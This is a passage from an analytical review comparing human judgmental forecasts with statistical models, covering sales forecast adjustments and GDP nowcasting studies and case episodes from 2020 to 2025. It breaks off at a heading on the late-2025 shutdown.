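Real growth rates have to be estimated, and errors in a model's estimate compound too. In the Swiss example, a modeler who estimated daily growth at 21% would forecast about 300,000 cases, and one who estimated 31% would forecast 3.2 million. If growth slows within the month, even the correct initial rate produces a forecast that is far too high. Someone who distrusts an early exponential trend may therefore be closer to the truth, although the experiments suggest that people would often guess low even without a reason to expect a slowdown.

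Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents the much-cited 1975 experiment as a case of flawed research. But the tendency to underestimate exponential growth also appears in newer experiments that used different methods. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

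In another of their experiments, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Those who worked toward a 15-day forecast in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who made the forecast in a single step. Stepwise forecasting had not helped in the older Dutch experiments, where people had to work out the growth rate from the series. It probably helped the Americans because each step was a doubling they could do in their heads.

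Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that the bias produced a much smaller error when the numbers fell than when they rose. About a quarter of their participants met the statistical standard in the numerical versions of the task. In a paid experiment reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?*, participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

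### Managers' changes to computer forecasts

Researchers can use company records to test judgment with real soft information and thousands of outcomes. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies (a retailer and makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products). In each company, software first produced a forecast from past sales, mostly by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives more weight to recent periods. Staff from marketing, sales, production and forecasting then met to discuss promotions, customers' plans, the weather and recent errors, and agreed on a final figure.

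The 2006 version of the study covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products, made one month ahead at the manufacturers and one week ahead at the retailer. Staff changed 19% of them. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts, and the retailer changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error of the forecasts that staff changed, with the median in brackets. The last column gives the error from using the latest sales figure as the forecast.

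| Change | Number | Software | After the change | Latest figure repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 4,013 | 29.1 (20.2) | 39.6 (17.6) | 39.8 (25.8) |
| Manufacturers, down | 3,392 | 46.9 (20.7) | 26.6 (15.7) | 41.4 (25.2) |
| Retailer, up | 3,049 | 32.1 (21.2) | 64.9 (43.2) | 27.6 (20.9) |
| Retailer, down | 2,409 | 40.9 (25.0) | 28.5 (20.9) | 24.5 (14.7) |

Downward changes clearly helped at the manufacturers. Upward changes reduced the median error there but raised the mean, so most of the damage came from a minority of very bad ones. The median upward change was 20% of the software's forecast, but some were so large that the mean was 57%. Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast between the two directions. If sales are 100, a forecast of zero is 100% off, which is the most an underestimate can be, while a forecast of 300 is 200% off, and overestimates have no limit.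 The medians, which depend much less on extreme cases, show a smaller difference in the same direction.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) puts the manufacturers' average gain at 3.6 percentage points across upward and downward changes. Its table implies that the gain over the same forecasts would have been about 9.3 points if they had made only the downward changes and otherwise kept the software's figure. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. About 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, against 28% of the downward ones. Bad timing, such as expecting a promotion to work a month too soon, does not seem to explain this, because when staff raised a forecast just after a change in the wrong direction, the new change was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time.

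Larger changes were more reliable. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, which is only slightly better than chance. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a big change takes courage, so people do it only when they have good information, while many small changes are just tinkering. Meehl wanted roughly this kind of check on claims of a broken leg, and the larger changes did better on it.

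The retailer's staff often estimated how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and called the result a forecast. Such a number is meant to be too high most of the time, so the very poor accuracy of their upward changes is weak evidence against judgment. Their downward changes were more accurate than the software but less accurate than repeating the latest sales figure, so that simple rule could have replaced the staff in those cases. The manufacturers' staff had lower median errors than the same rule for both upward and downward changes, so simplicity alone cannot explain their success.

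Part of their success came from the weakness of the software, which had no information about promotions or price changes. Some companies made it weaker by fitting it to only three years of sales, or occasionally to the last six months, because they believed that older patterns no longer applied. Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had tested this belief. Staff at these companies then corrected forecasts that more data might have improved.

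Evidence from other companies is compatible with a modest benefit. In four studies of a single company, published between 1986 and 1992, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that revisions tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally, while adding bias. Lawrence and colleagues (2000) found that judgmental forecasts at 13 large manufacturers were generally biased and made poor use of the available information. Laboratory results may not carry over directly to companies. Participants in a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes ignored the statistical forecast when allowing for promotions, whereas company staff generally gave it too much weight.

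The company studies cannot isolate the cause of an improvement as an experiment can, because staff chose which forecasts to change and may have picked the ones where the software was obviously wrong. Experimenters can assign information at random, but most of their participants have been students, often forecasting artificial series about which there was nothing to know beyond the numbers. The company data are also limited as evidence of an early advantage, because Fildes and colleagues left out products without a continuous forecast history, which would tend to exclude recent launches. The manufacturers' staff therefore showed that they could add news about next month to a model's forecasts for established products, where the model already had past sales data.

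## Economic forecasts compared over many quarters

GDP forecasts allow a more direct test of early judgment than company sales records do. Economists publish their forecasts on known dates and the monthly data come out on a schedule, so a researcher can compare economists with a model at several points in the same release cycle, over dozens of quarters. The results depend a good deal on which model is used and how recent the economists' forecasts are.

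### GDPNow against professional economists

The most direct test is in the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow's Second Quarter Forecast* (2017), a blog post by Patrick Higgins. He used past forecasts from GDPNow and the Blue Chip consensus to calculate which weighted average of the two would have come closest to BEA's first estimate, depending on the number of days left until the release. The best weight on GDPNow was lowest, at 0.34, about 83 days before the release, when the model has the least data for the quarter. It had reached its maximum of 0.55 by about 54 days before. The consensus's weight therefore fell from about two-thirds to a little under half within a month, as one would expect if judgment had an early advantage.

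The advantage was probably modest. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), a best weight of 0.34 on the model implies that its RMSE was about 18% higher than the consensus's, and a weight of 0.55 implies that it was about 5% lower. The evidence is also thin, because GDPNow's stored forecasts began in August 2011 and cover at most 23 quarters. The confidence bands are so wide that even the positive weight on the model early in the quarter could be due to chance.

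When the Blue Chip consensus of economists was below the GDPNow model's forecast about 80 days before the release, GDPNow tended to turn out too high. On 5 May 2017, GDPNow forecast second-quarter growth of 3.7%, and this pattern implied that the forecast was nearly a percentage point too high. But GDPNow's forecasts at this stage of the quarter had been 0.9 to 2.0 points too high since late 2015, and a statistician could have corrected for this without consulting economists.

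Closer to the release, the model and the economists were about equally accurate. In a 2016 comparison covering 19 quarters, the Atlanta Fed found that GDPNow's average error about two weeks before the release was 0.56 percentage points, against 0.60 for the *Wall Street Journal* consensus. GDPNow was also more accurate than 43 of the 49 individual economists in the survey, so much of the consensus's accuracy came from averaging their forecasts.

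The professionals' early advantage had disappeared when Higgins looked at the record again in May 2025, in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*. Before the pandemic, GDPNow's forecasts were generally moderately less accurate than the professionals' two and a half months before the release, and about as accurate within a month of it. From early 2021 to early 2025, however, GDPNow was slightly more accurate than the Blue Chip consensus even 80 days out. The economy also became harder for both to forecast. GDPNow's errors 20 days before the release were now about as large as its errors at 80 days had been before the pandemic.

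Some of the model's later success was luck. The Blue Chip economists were slightly better at forecasting the contributions of consumer spending, trade and the other components, but GDPNow's component errors happened to cancel out more. The same seems to have happened closer to the release. In slides covering 2021 to mid-2025, Higgins puts the average error 20 days before the release at 0.62 point for GDPNow and 1.12 for Blue Chip, but their errors for consumer spending were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.53.

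The professionals' early advantage appeared in one set of about 20 quarters and disappeared in the next, and either result could be due to chance. The pandemic may also have changed the economy in ways that made their experience less useful. It is hard to tell from so few quarters.

### The G7 countries, 1999–2013

Jansen and de Winter used a larger sample of seven countries and 60 quarters. For each country, they estimated a dynamic factor model on roughly 30 to 36 monthly indicators and re-estimated it every month on the latest 15 years of data. To avoid picking a good version in hindsight, they averaged the forecasts of all 42 versions they considered. For judgmental forecasts, they used the averages published by Consensus Economics, which surveys about 15 to 28 analysts per country.

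Jansen and de Winter forecast each quarter's growth six times, once a month. For the second quarter, which the table uses as an example, the first forecast dates from mid-March and the last from mid-August. The analysts update their forecasts only in the last month of each quarter. A ratio below 1 means the consensus had a lower RMSE than the model. The US errors are in percentage points of quarterly growth, and are approximate because Jansen and de Winter published them as ratios to a benchmark.

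| Forecast made in | Age of survey | US consensus RMSE | US model RMSE | US ratio | Average G7 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | New | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| April | 1 month | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| May | 2 months | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| June | New | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| July | 1 month | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| August | 2 months | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

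For the US, a new consensus forecast had an RMSE 10% below the model's one quarter ahead and 19% below it in the last month of the quarter being forecast. These averages obscure a sharp change in 2008. The next table gives the ratios for new surveys only.

| Country | Quarter ahead, 1999–2007 | Same quarter, 1999–2007 | Quarter ahead, 2008–2013 | Same quarter, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.26 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
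| France | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Germany | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Italy | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Japan | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| UK | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| US | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

In the calm years before 2008, the analysts mostly had little or no advantage over the model, and their forecasts one quarter ahead were clearly worse in four countries. The one big exception was Germany's current quarter. From 2008, the analysts' forecasts beat the model's in every country, except for Japan's current quarter.

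Jansen and de Winter suggest three reasons for the change. Analysts may work harder on their forecasts in turbulent times, and a mechanical model may handle extreme figures poorly. The test may also have been unfair to analysts in the earlier period, because the factor model comes from research published in 2011 and analysts in 1999 probably had cruder tools.

The later period has only 24 quarters, including the collapse of 2008–09, so a few crisis quarters could account for much of the improvement. Jansen and de Winter estimated the weights in the best-fitting combination on the previous four to eight years, so most of the estimates still used some data from the crisis. The 80–90% weight on new consensus forecasts by the end of the sample therefore may not mean that the analysts kept their lead after the crisis.

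Much of the models' reputation also comes from their performance in recessions. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) evaluated the weekly output of the New York Fed's factor model for 2002 to mid-2020. In expansions, the model was at best about as accurate as a forecast that repeats the historical average, but in recessions its mean squared error was about 90% lower than that forecast's. The G7 analysts' result after 2008 is therefore more impressive, because they beat a factor model in the kind of period when such models are most useful. In an ordinary quarter, however, forecasters who beat the model early on may have beaten a forecast no better than the historical average.

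Other European studies broadly support the finding that analysts had information the models lacked. Jansen, Jin and de Winter (2016), in *Forecasting and nowcasting real GDP*, tested 12 models for the euro area and its five largest countries over 1996–2011. A dynamic factor model performed best, but analysts' forecasts often contained information that could have improved it. The study used revised data, which tends to favour models, so the method is unlikely to explain the analysts' contribution. For Britain, Smith (2016), in *Nowcasting UK GDP during the Depression*, found that bridge equations, factor models and regressions that mix monthly with quarterly data performed similarly, and that none could consistently beat a consensus of professional forecasters.

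### Old surveys and false crossovers

In the US figures, the model's error falls from 0.54 in March to 0.48 in May as two months of data are released, while the consensus forecast's error stays at 0.49. The consensus error is constant because Consensus Economics does not survey the analysts again until June. Their error then drops to 0.35, giving them a larger lead over the model than in March. A researcher whose data stopped in May would have concluded that analysts lose their advantage as data arrive, when they had in fact been learning from the same data.

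In the second run of months, from June to August, the model and the analysts' consensus end up equally accurate. This might be the real crossover, since the model now has nearly all the monthly data for the quarter. But the analysts were not surveyed about the same quarter in July or August, so we can't tell how well they would have done by then. In Britain, even the two-month-old consensus had an RMSE 25% below the model's.

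The clean comparisons are therefore those made on the day of a survey. Blue Chip polls forecasters monthly, so its forecasts go out of date less than those of a quarterly survey. Higgins found that the weight on GDPNow was lowest 83 days before the GDP release and had risen to 0.55 by 54 days before it. Two Blue Chip polls take place close to those dates, about 80 and 50 days before the release, so the age of the survey probably explains little of that change.

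Combining the forecasts partly makes up for an old survey. Jansen and de Winter estimated the weights using only what a forecaster would have known at the time. The table compares their weighted average for the US with each forecast on its own. All the figures are RMSEs relative to the model's.

| Forecast made in | Consensus | Weighted average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (new survey) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
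| May (2 months old) | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| June (new survey) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| August (2 months old) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

An American forecaster would have done slightly better to ignore the model when the survey was new. Once the survey was old, the average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either one, because the survey still contained information that the model lacked and the model had two more months of data.

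Combining the model's forecasts with judgmental forecasts reduced the model's RMSE by 20–35% after 2008 for many G7 countries, in at least some months. Before 2008 the gains were often below 10%, though in the last month of the quarter they reached 33% for Germany and 16% for Britain. There was almost no gain for Japan. Jansen and de Winter also tried a more flexible formula, which did not require the weights to add up to one and could correct for bias. It worked very well for Italy, but for the US it was less accurate than the model alone in five of the six months. Extra weights are hard to estimate accurately from only a few years of data.

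### Why the lead grew after some data had arrived

The analysts had a bigger lead over the model in June than in March in every country except Japan, both before and after 2008. If judgment mainly helped when data are scarce, their lead should have been bigger in March. In the US, the model's error fell by about a fifth between the two surveys, while the consensus forecast's error fell by almost 30%. The first monthly releases for the quarter seem to have helped the analysts more than they helped the model.

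Jansen and de Winter's explanation is that subjective insight may be more useful once analysts have some data on the quarter itself. For example, a forecaster who hears of a strike at a large carmaker can judge its effect better after seeing a month of production figures. The model's design may also matter. Their model estimated GDP from what headline series had in common. Analysts can instead estimate GDP from its components, much as the statistical agency will, and allow for a series that is misleading that month.

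GDPNow does build up GDP from its parts, and before the pandemic the professionals' lead over it shrank as data arrived, so the two sets of results may be compatible. When the first releases appear, people can extend their lead over a model that makes poor use of them, whereas their best chance of beating a model that closely follows the official method comes before the data arrive. This is only a guess, since the two comparisons also differ in their surveys and years, but it would mean that the timing of judgment's advantage depends partly on which model it is compared with.

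The Federal Reserve's forecasts support the idea that experts are especially good at assessing the present. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, Fed staff prepare a judgmental forecast, long known as the Greenbook. *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, by Faust and Wright, compared 145 of these forecasts, from 1980 to 2000, with ten statistical methods that used the data as they stood on the same dates.

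For growth in the current quarter, the staff's RMSE was 2.17 points at an annual rate, while those of the ten methods ranged from 2.71 to 3.31. Even this lead was statistically significant against only five of the ten. For the next quarter, the staff's RMSE was 2.75, the same as that of an autoregression, a simple equation that predicts growth from its own recent values.

Faust and Wright then gave the statistical methods the staff's estimate for the current quarter, as though it were data. The staff no longer led for later quarters, which is evidence against their also having a special ability to see where the economy was heading. For the following quarter, the autoregression had an RMSE of 2.66 and the best of the other methods 2.48, both slightly better than the staff. Beyond the current quarter, the most accurate mixture gave about equal weight to the staff and one of the statistical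 methods, though it was only modestly better than either alone.

It is less clear how much of the staff's current-quarter lead came from judgment. The statistical methods used quarterly data up to the previous quarter, whereas the staff could read every monthly report released since. A modern nowcasting model would also have had those reports. The staff also reproduced parts of BEA's calculations and allowed for events such as dock strikes and hurricanes. Of these advantages, only the allowances for such events clearly came from judgment.

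The pattern for inflation was different. When the ten methods had data through the previous quarter, the staff's forecasts of the GDP price index were more accurate than those of every method at all distances up to five quarters ahead. A forecast made five quarters ahead is early in the sense that its horizon is long, and experts can have an advantage at that horizon for one economic series but not for another. Faust and Wright leave open whether the staff had more information about inflation or made better use of the information everyone had.

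### Liebermann's two answers

Liebermann (2010), in *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP*, solved the problem of the missing monthly data. The study reconstructed 59 American data series as they stood on each day from October 2000 to June 2010 and used them in a factor model. It then compared the model's forecasts with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters on the survey's response deadline, near the middle of the quarter, so that neither forecast was older than the other.

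The table shows mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression, so lower is better. One column averages over many versions of the factor model. The other uses the version that turned out best, which nobody could have identified in advance.

| Quarter being forecast | Professional survey | Average of model versions | Best version in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
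| Next | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Two ahead | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Three ahead | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Four ahead | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The survey's RMSE was about 14% lower than the average model's for the current quarter and 16% lower for the next one. Three quarters ahead it was only 1% lower, and neither was much better than the autoregression. Judgment therefore lost most of its advantage at longer horizons, where neither method could predict much, at least about growth.

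By the end of the quarter, all five versions of the model in the study had mean squared errors between 0.30 and 0.38 times the autoregression's, lower than the survey's had been about six weeks earlier. As with the G7 figures, the professionals might have improved too if they had been surveyed again.

The study's best-known conclusion seems to contradict the table. Liebermann wrote in 2010 that the survey added no information to the best version of the model, and that the professionals' supposed superiority was weak. Yet Jansen and de Winter cite the later journal version as evidence that analysts know things that models miss. The disagreement comes down to an equation that uses both forecasts to explain actual growth:

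$$\text{growth} = \alpha + \beta_m \times \text{model} + \beta_s \times \text{survey}$$

If the survey adds nothing to the model, $\beta_s$ should be close to zero. The results for the survey's deadline day were as follows.

| Version of the model | Weight on model | Weight on survey | Extra variation explained by survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 0.56 | 0.63 | 7 points |
| Average of versions | −0.08 | 1.09* | 14 points |
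| Chosen by Akaike criterion | −0.02 | 1.04* | 15 points |
| Chosen by Bayesian criterion | −0.16 | 1.15* | 16 points |
| Chosen by Bai and Ng's criteria | 0.35 | 0.75* | 8 points |

An asterisk marks a weight that differs from zero at the 10% significance level or better. The three criteria are standard rules for choosing a model from past data, so a forecaster could have used any of the last four versions at the time. The survey added information to each of those four, but none of them added anything measurable to the survey.

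The claim that the survey added nothing therefore depends on the version that Liebermann picked afterward. Even in that version, the survey's estimated weight was slightly larger than the model's, and neither was significant. The two forecasts were too similar for the equation to separate their contributions, so the result does not show that the survey added nothing.

Two or three weeks later, at the start of the quarter's third month, the survey's weight was no longer significant against any version of the model. The 2010 results can therefore support either reading, depending on the model version and the date. In the journal article, *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP*, Liebermann (2014) concludes more cautiously that the model "fares well" relative to the survey. The earlier results suggest that a new survey was useful to someone forecasting in real time, but only for a short time.

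### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons cover too few quarters to change this picture. Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Growth in the Second Quarter* (2026), a blog's running comparison of forecasts, ranked the *Wall Street Journal* survey as the best predictor in the two most recent quarters and found that GDPNow did poorly in the last three. One of the survey's wins came in a quarter when all the forecasts were poor. According to the blog's *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026), all four of the models, markets and surveys it tracks forecast growth well above 2% for the last quarter of 2025, but BEA's first estimate was 1.4%, which it later revised down to 0.5%. The blog uses forecasts from just before each release, so its comparisons provide little evidence about the early part of the cycle.

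Large language models are a newer forecasting tool that can use news as well as numbers. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares several of them with Bloomberg's consensus of economists on data released in February and March 2026. The consensus error for GDP was small from the outset, and no language model materially improved on it. For producer prices, the consensus error stayed high, and every language model beat the consensus near the release.

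Two months of releases are weak evidence, and the study's design also makes the earliest dates hard to interpret. Where the economists had not yet published a forecast, the study used their first one as though it had already existed. This gives the economists' forecasts the benefit of information from later in the cycle, the reverse of the problem with old surveys, and could make judgment falsely appear to have an early advantage.

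## Single economic shocks: four cases in which models and forecasters disagreed or failed together

Averages over many quarters show how often economists beat a model, but reveal little about how they do it. Single quarters reveal more, because the forecasts are dated and it is fairly clear what a forecaster could have known at the time. Economists were far more accurate than the models in spring 2020, but far less accurate than one model in summer 2023. In early 2025, knowledge about gold imports improved a model, and at the end of that year models and economists were both wrong.

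### Spring 2020

*Forecasting the Economy During COVID-19* (Ross and Ross, 2020) reports that the Bloomberg consensus forecast for US GDP growth in the second quarter of 2020 fell from an annual rate of 1.8% on 12 March to −22% a month later. There were almost no official data on the quarter yet, so forecasters used lockdown orders, the government's list of essential work and daily figures such as phone locations and airport passengers to estimate each industry's losses. They then added up the losses and typically fed them into a large model of the economy, so the forecasts were judgmental even though much of the arithmetic was done with a model.

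The nowcasting models could not use this information. The Atlanta Fed (2020) warned that GDPNow would reflect the pandemic only through published data and the model's usual dynamics. The table shows both models' estimates up to the release. Most of the figures come from Calculated Risk's weekly roundup, *Q2 GDP Forecasts* (2020), and the earliest from FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 slumps to -0.4%* (2020). The last ones come from FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020) and investingLive's *Final Atlanta Fed GDPNow forecast -32.1%* (2020). The outcome was −32.9%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020).

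| Date in 2020 | New York Fed model | GDPNow | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | −0.4% | not yet running | – |
| Mid-April | −7.9% | not yet running | −22% (Bloomberg consensus) |
| 1 May | −9.3% | −16.6% | −30% (Merrill Lynch) |
| 8 May | −31.2% | −34.9% | −30% (Merrill Lynch) |
| 22 May | −30.5% | −41.9% | −40% (Merrill Lynch) |
| 29 May | −35.5% | −51.2% | −39.7% (Merrill Lynch) |
| 12 June | −25.9% | −48.5% | −39.8% (Merrill Lynch) |
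| 24 July | −14.3% | −34.7% | −36% (Merrill Lynch) |
| Last before release | −13.7% | −32.1% | −34.8% (market consensus) |

On 1 May, Calculated Risk pointed out that the models were missing much of the collapse and would catch up as data arrived. GDPNow's estimate was −17.6% on 5 May. The economists' first lead over the models ended on 8 May, when the April jobs report came out.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) contains the best-known human forecast of the quarter. Its 42 forecasters expected GDP to fall 32.2%, where the previous survey's forecast was for growth of 2.1%. They missed the first estimate by only 0.7 point, about 11 weeks before it was published. This is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the survey's deadline was in mid-May. The forecasters had probably seen the jobs report by then, and GDPNow was at about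 −35% that week. The mid-April consensus is stronger evidence for early judgment, because it missed by 11 points when the New York Fed's model missed by 25.

The survey's accuracy was also partly luck. By 22 May, Merrill Lynch expected −40% for the second quarter and Goldman Sachs −39%. Goldman separately forecast that the first published figure would be −31.5%, implying that later vintages would show a deeper fall. It had made the same distinction for the first quarter. On 24 April, as Calculated Risk reported, Goldman forecast a first estimate of −4.8% and a final figure of −8.3%, while GDPNow was at −0.3% and the New York Fed's model at −0.4%. The first estimate was −4.8%, but by July BEA had revised it only to −5.0%. By September, BEA had revised the second quarter up, to −31.4%. Goldman's economists predicted the first figures very well but, at least over those months, predicted the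 revisions poorly.

GDPNow fell too far in late May and early June, reaching −53.8% on 4 June. The largest drop came on 29 May, when a report on April's incomes and spending lowered the nowcast by more than 10 points. With little data beyond April, the model projected the rest of the quarter largely from an extraordinarily bad month. Economists could see that states were starting to reopen, which may be why Merrill Lynch stayed near −40%. GDPNow recovered as the data for May and June came in, and its final nowcast missed by 0.8 point.

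The New York Fed's model moved the other way. Its estimate rose by 10 points in the week to 5 June on better-than-expected data, according to Sengezer (2020), in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%*, and finished 19 points too high. In a comment on TheMoneyIllusion's *Nowcast bleg* (2020), a reader who had built a similar nowcast suggested that the model might have erred by working in growth rates without accounting for levels. The reader put April's fall in output at almost 10% and May's rebound at about 5%. If output also fell by 5% in March and rose by 2% in June, average output in the second quarter was 9.5% lower than in the first, an annual rate of −33%. Yet output in June was only 3.6% lower than in March, an annual rate of about −14%. In a model that relied too heavily on monthly changes, the rebound would have cancelled most of April's fall. A blog comment is weak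 evidence, but the arithmetic shows that this kind of error could be large enough to explain the miss.

The New York Fed stopped publishing the nowcast in September 2021 and launched a rebuilt version two years later. When the new model is run on the data available in each week of 2020, its estimate falls to −143.1% in early May, an impossible rate of decline, and ends at −36.6%. The model produces these estimates even with the benefit of hindsight, since it includes a special factor that is active only from March to September 2020. Its 68% probability band is never much more than about 6.5 points wide, although the central estimate moves by more than 100 points during the quarter.

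### When the economists' lead ended

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tracked one model's forecasts beyond the initial shock. They deliberately made no changes to the model, a vector autoregression with 11 monthly and quarterly series, except to estimate it only on data up to January 2020. At the end of April it forecast a second-quarter fall of 2.8%, not annualized, but the actual fall was 9.4%. The professional survey was much closer, though its respondents had up to two more weeks of information.

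A month later the model was too pessimistic instead. Its estimates came from decades of data in which shocks to the economy lasted, so once it had April's figures it forecast that GDP would remain 15–20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021. GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level during 2021. The professionals expected a much faster recovery and were again more accurate, but they still underestimated the rebound. They forecast growth of 10.6% for the third quarter, and BEA's first estimate was 33.1%.

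From July, the unmodified model's forecasts were generally as good as the survey's or better. For GDP over the following year, the model's forecasts were accurate and the survey's were too pessimistic. This single episode shows a clear crossover. Expert judgment was more accurate while the lockdown was missing from the data and while its first effects distorted the model's forecasts, but that advantage disappeared within about three months.

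### Borrowing the errors of 2008

A statistician who knows that a crisis has begun can also adjust a model by formula. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, assumed that models would go wrong in 2020 much as they had in the financial crisis. They first ran each model as though it were September 2008 and recorded its errors. They then added those errors to the same model's forecasts for 2020:

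$$\text{corrected}_{2020Q1+h} = \text{forecast}_{2020Q1+h} + (\text{actual} - \text{forecast})_{2008Q3+h}$$

Here *h* is the number of quarters after the starting quarter. Forecasters call this an intercept correction, because it shifts the forecast up or down without changing how the model responds to data. Foroni and colleagues also tried re-estimating the models on data from 2008–2011 alone. The table shows their average nowcasts for the first quarter of 2020, made with data up to March. BEA's first estimate for that quarter was −4.8%.

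| Monthly indicator in the model | Original | Corrected by 2008 errors | Re-estimated on 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.33% | −0.54% | −4.22% |
| Employment | 1.98% | 0.91% | −0.63% |
| Credit spread | −0.43% | −2.91% | 1.23% |
| Stock market volatility | −0.34% | −4.66% | −7.56% |
| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.06% | −1.45% | −0.67% |
| Financial conditions index | 2.99% | −0.94% | −0.58% |

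The correction helped for five of the six indicators. It made the industrial production nowcast worse because those models had, on average, predicted too low a figure for the third quarter of 2008, so the correction raised the 2020 figure. Re-estimation also helped in most cases, but its results were more erratic. These nowcasts were not true forecasts, since BEA had published the first-quarter figure more than a month before the first draft of the paper.

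For the second quarter, Foroni and colleagues applied the correction to forecasts available at the end of March. This lowered the New York Fed's forecast from 0.3% to −11.0% and the professional survey's from 2.1% to −7.4%. Both changes were in the right direction, but the corrected forecasts were still no more than a third of the actual fall. By mid-April, economists reading the news were forecasting −22%.

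*How Macroeconomic Forecasters Adjusted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ho 2021) compares its corrected forecasts with the outcomes. The corrected forecast for investment was a 25% fall, close to the actual 27%, but the forecast for GDP was a 10% fall, and GDP actually fell 33%. The corrections relied on an analogy with a financial crisis, which hits investment especially hard, whereas lockdowns closed restaurants and hotels. The analogy also exaggerated how long the damage would last. Some average corrected forecasts still had GDP below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2022.

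Ho (2021) argues in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* that forecasters could have anticipated some of these differences. For example, Ho notes that many of the layoffs in 2020 were temporary, which was a reason to expect unemployment to fall faster than after earlier recessions. Intercept correction is a mechanical way to apply a judgment, but someone still has to decide whether the present resembles 2008 and in which respects.

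### Summer 2023

In August 2023, GDPNow was forecasting third-quarter growth of about 5%, while the Wall Street consensus was 1.8%. BEA's first estimate, in late October, was 4.9%. Bloomberg (2023) reports that many economists started the quarter expecting a recession soon. That expectation was wrong, and it strongly influenced their forecasts because they had few data. Consumer spending grew at a 4% rate that quarter, its fastest since 2021.

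The economists had access to the monthly reports that the model used and to its published forecast. One of them, Kathy Bostjancic of the insurer Nationwide, said that economists "were lagging behind", and Bloomberg notes that they are sometimes slow to update their own models. Old forecasts in the consensus may therefore explain part of the August gap, but a gap of more than three points is hard to explain by old forecasts alone.

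At least one economist, Stephen Stanley of Santander, didn't miss it and forecast 5.3%. The consensus eventually rose to 4.5%, which made it slightly more accurate than GDPNow's final 5.4%. The model was more accurate early in the quarter and the economists had caught up by the end, which is the reverse of what the early-judgment hypothesis predicts.

### Gold in early 2025

In early 2025, American importers brought in unusually large amounts of gold, $32.6 billion worth in January alone. The monthly trade report counts gold bars as imports, but BEA leaves gold bought as an investment out of GDP. GDPNow relied on the trade report and subtracted the gold like any other import. This was a real broken-leg case, and it was easy to correct because forecasters could get the amount of gold from the same trade figures.

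The Atlanta Fed built a second version of the model that removes gold from trade in goods. It began running this version on 6 March and kept publishing the standard one alongside it. On 29 April, the standard model's final nowcast was −2.7% and the gold-adjusted model's was −1.5%. The first estimate, published a day later, was −0.3%, so the adjustment halved the error from 2.4 percentage points to 1.2.

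Higgins traces much of the remaining error to inventories. An imported good that goes into a warehouse should have no net effect on GDP, because the rise in inventories offsets the subtraction for imports. If the inventory figures miss the good, only the subtraction is left and GDP looks too low. Goods imports rose at an annual rate of 50.9% that quarter. Both versions of GDPNow had inventories adding 0.30 point to growth, while BEA's figure was 2.25 points. That gap of almost two points is larger than the adjusted model's total error, so errors in other components must have offset some of it.

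When Higgins put BEA's hand-adjusted wholesale figures for March into GDPNow, the contribution from inventories rose by 0.84 percentage point, which would have brought the nowcast to about −0.7%. A forecaster who understood the accounts might have suspected that the imported goods were missing from the inventory data, but predicting how much BEA would add for them was much harder. Both nowcasts came from GDPNow, so the episode is evidence that human knowledge can improve a model, but it doesn't show that economists would have beaten it.

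### The shutdown of late 2025

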